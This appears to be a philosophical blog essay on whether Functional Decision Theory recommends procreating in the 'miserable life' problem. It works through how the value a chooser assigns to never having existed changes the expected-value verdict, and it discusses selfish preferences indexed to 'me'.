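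If existing is better for people whose lives are worth living, then adding such people to the world benefits them, and if nobody else is made worse off, it is hard to deny that the world is better overall. Suppose we add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living to a very happy population, then share out well-being equally, which raises the average very slightly but leaves everybody only just above zero. Each step looks like an improvement, so the crowded world of barely tolerable lives turns out better than the original happy one. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves and Cusbert point out that it may also be less repugnant if the extra people are better off for existing.

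### What decision theory needs

Schwarz's argument doesn't depend on any of this, because decision theory ranks outcomes by how much the chooser prefers them, not by how good they are for the chooser. People have preferences about worlds that don't contain them. A woman whose mother died giving birth to her might wish that she had never been conceived, so that her mother could have lived. She needn't think this would have been better for *her*, and Broome's argument gives her no reason to stop wishing it. Similarly, the chooser can prefer a world in which they exist, even if their misery makes that world bad for them.

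The preference also needs a strength, which decision theorists often measure with gambles. On Heighn's figures, the chooser would be indifferent between the miserable life for certain and a gamble with a one in ten chance of the happy childless life and a nine in ten chance of never having existed. Nobody could offer that gamble, and no choice could show whether the chooser had judged it correctly. People who think a preference must be able to show up in choices will refuse to assign a number to never existing. I don't think this objection is decisive, since the woman's wish about her mother seems real, but it does make the exact figure rather arbitrary.

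And the exact figure matters. Let *N* be the value of never having existed. With Heighn's probabilities, the two options are worth:

EU(procreate) = 0.99 × 100,000 + 0.01 × *N*

EU(refrain) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × *N*

Procreating is worth more than refraining only if *N*, the value of never existing, is below about 90,800. Ranking never existing just below a miserable life isn't enough, because refraining still leaves a small chance of a happy life. Schwarz's chooser *highly* values existing, so an *N* well below 90,800 fits the story.

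### How the verdict changes

| How the chooser regards never having existed | Value of procreating | Value of refraining | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| much worse than the misery (*N* = 0) | 99,000 | 10,000 | procreate |
| slightly worse than the misery (*N* = 95,000) | 99,950 | 104,050 | refrain |
| exactly as good as the misery (*N* = 100,000) | 100,000 | 109,000 | refrain |
| not worth counting either way | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | refrain |
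| impossible to compare with any life | undefined | undefined | nothing |

The last row is for someone who agrees with Broome and cares only about what is good or bad for them. Each sum then contains a term with no value, so neither has a total. If the link were perfect, procreating would be worth exactly 100,000, but refraining would still have no value, so the chooser couldn't infer that 100,000 is more. Schwarz's point about acts with probability 0 also applies here.

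The value of never existing, *N*, is harder to choose for the indifferent people HonoreDB mentions. If it is zero, on the grounds that never existing is neither good nor bad, FDT advises them to have children. They would then give up nine-tenths of the value of their life to make their existence more likely, though they say they don't mind whether they exist, so zero can't be a good model of indifference. Setting *N* equal to the value of the miserable life gives more sensible advice, but a person who doesn't mind never having existed presumably wouldn't mind it in place of a happy life either. No single number can express this, because if never existing were exactly as good as each life, the two lives would be equally good, and the chooser doesn't believe that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Broome rejects a similar idea about whole populations, that adding a person whose well-being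 falls within some range leaves the world exactly as good as before.

The fourth row shows what happens if the chooser drops the cases in which they were never born and compares only the lives that remain. This seems closest to what the indifferent person means, and the chooser then refrains. But it departs from FDT's formula, which includes every outcome. The chance of having been born no longer affects the answer, and the chooser reasons much as followers of CDT and EDT do.

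At the other extreme, HonoreDB says that only someone who finds never having existed *infinitely* bad should put having descendants above everything else. In Heighn's version, FDT couldn't rank the options for such a person, because each carries some chance of never existing and would therefore be infinitely bad.

The remaining case is a chooser who strongly, but not infinitely, prefers a world that contains them. Schwarz's reasoning holds for this chooser if the link between their decision and their father's is strong enough. A follower of CDT with the same preference would still choose not to procreate.

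### Preferences about "me"

A 2026 exchange under omnizoid's *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* suggests that FDT can't easily work with any other kind of chooser. A reader replied to omnizoid's point about selfish simulations that FDT, like every other decision theory, becomes "kind of incoherent" if you are selfish about whichever copy you happen to be.

The reader's example was a person who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between having one scoop of ice cream himself and giving the other copy two. Before the copying, a selfish person wants the chooser to give the two scoops away, since he might turn out to be either copy. Once he knows he is the chooser, he wants the single scoop. The reader's solution was to want things to go well for the other copy too.

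A commenter under MacAskill's essay had made a more technical version of the point about updateless theories. These theories assign a value to each complete history of the world. Selfish values of this sort also need a pointer that marks one person in the history as "me". The same history can then have different values to me, depending on which person the pointer marks.

The pointer has someone to point to in the bomb and ice cream cases, but not in a history where the chooser was never born, so a purely self-centred chooser has no value to assign to that history. Greaves and Cusbert face the same problem. Philosophers often represent a person's situation as a world paired with someone who exists in it, and there is no such pair for a person who was never born. This is one reason Greaves and Cusbert treat lives as bundles of properties instead.

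The chooser can avoid this by describing the preference without the pointer, as a wish that the world contain a particular person with this name and these parents. Anyone could share that wish, and the chooser's friends might hold it more strongly than the chooser does. FDT can work with this preference, but it sounds more like devotion to someone than self-interest. HonoreDB may be right that most people like having themselves in the universe. But for FDT to give the advice it does in Heighn's version, they would have to like it enough to accept a life worth a tenth of the one they could have had.
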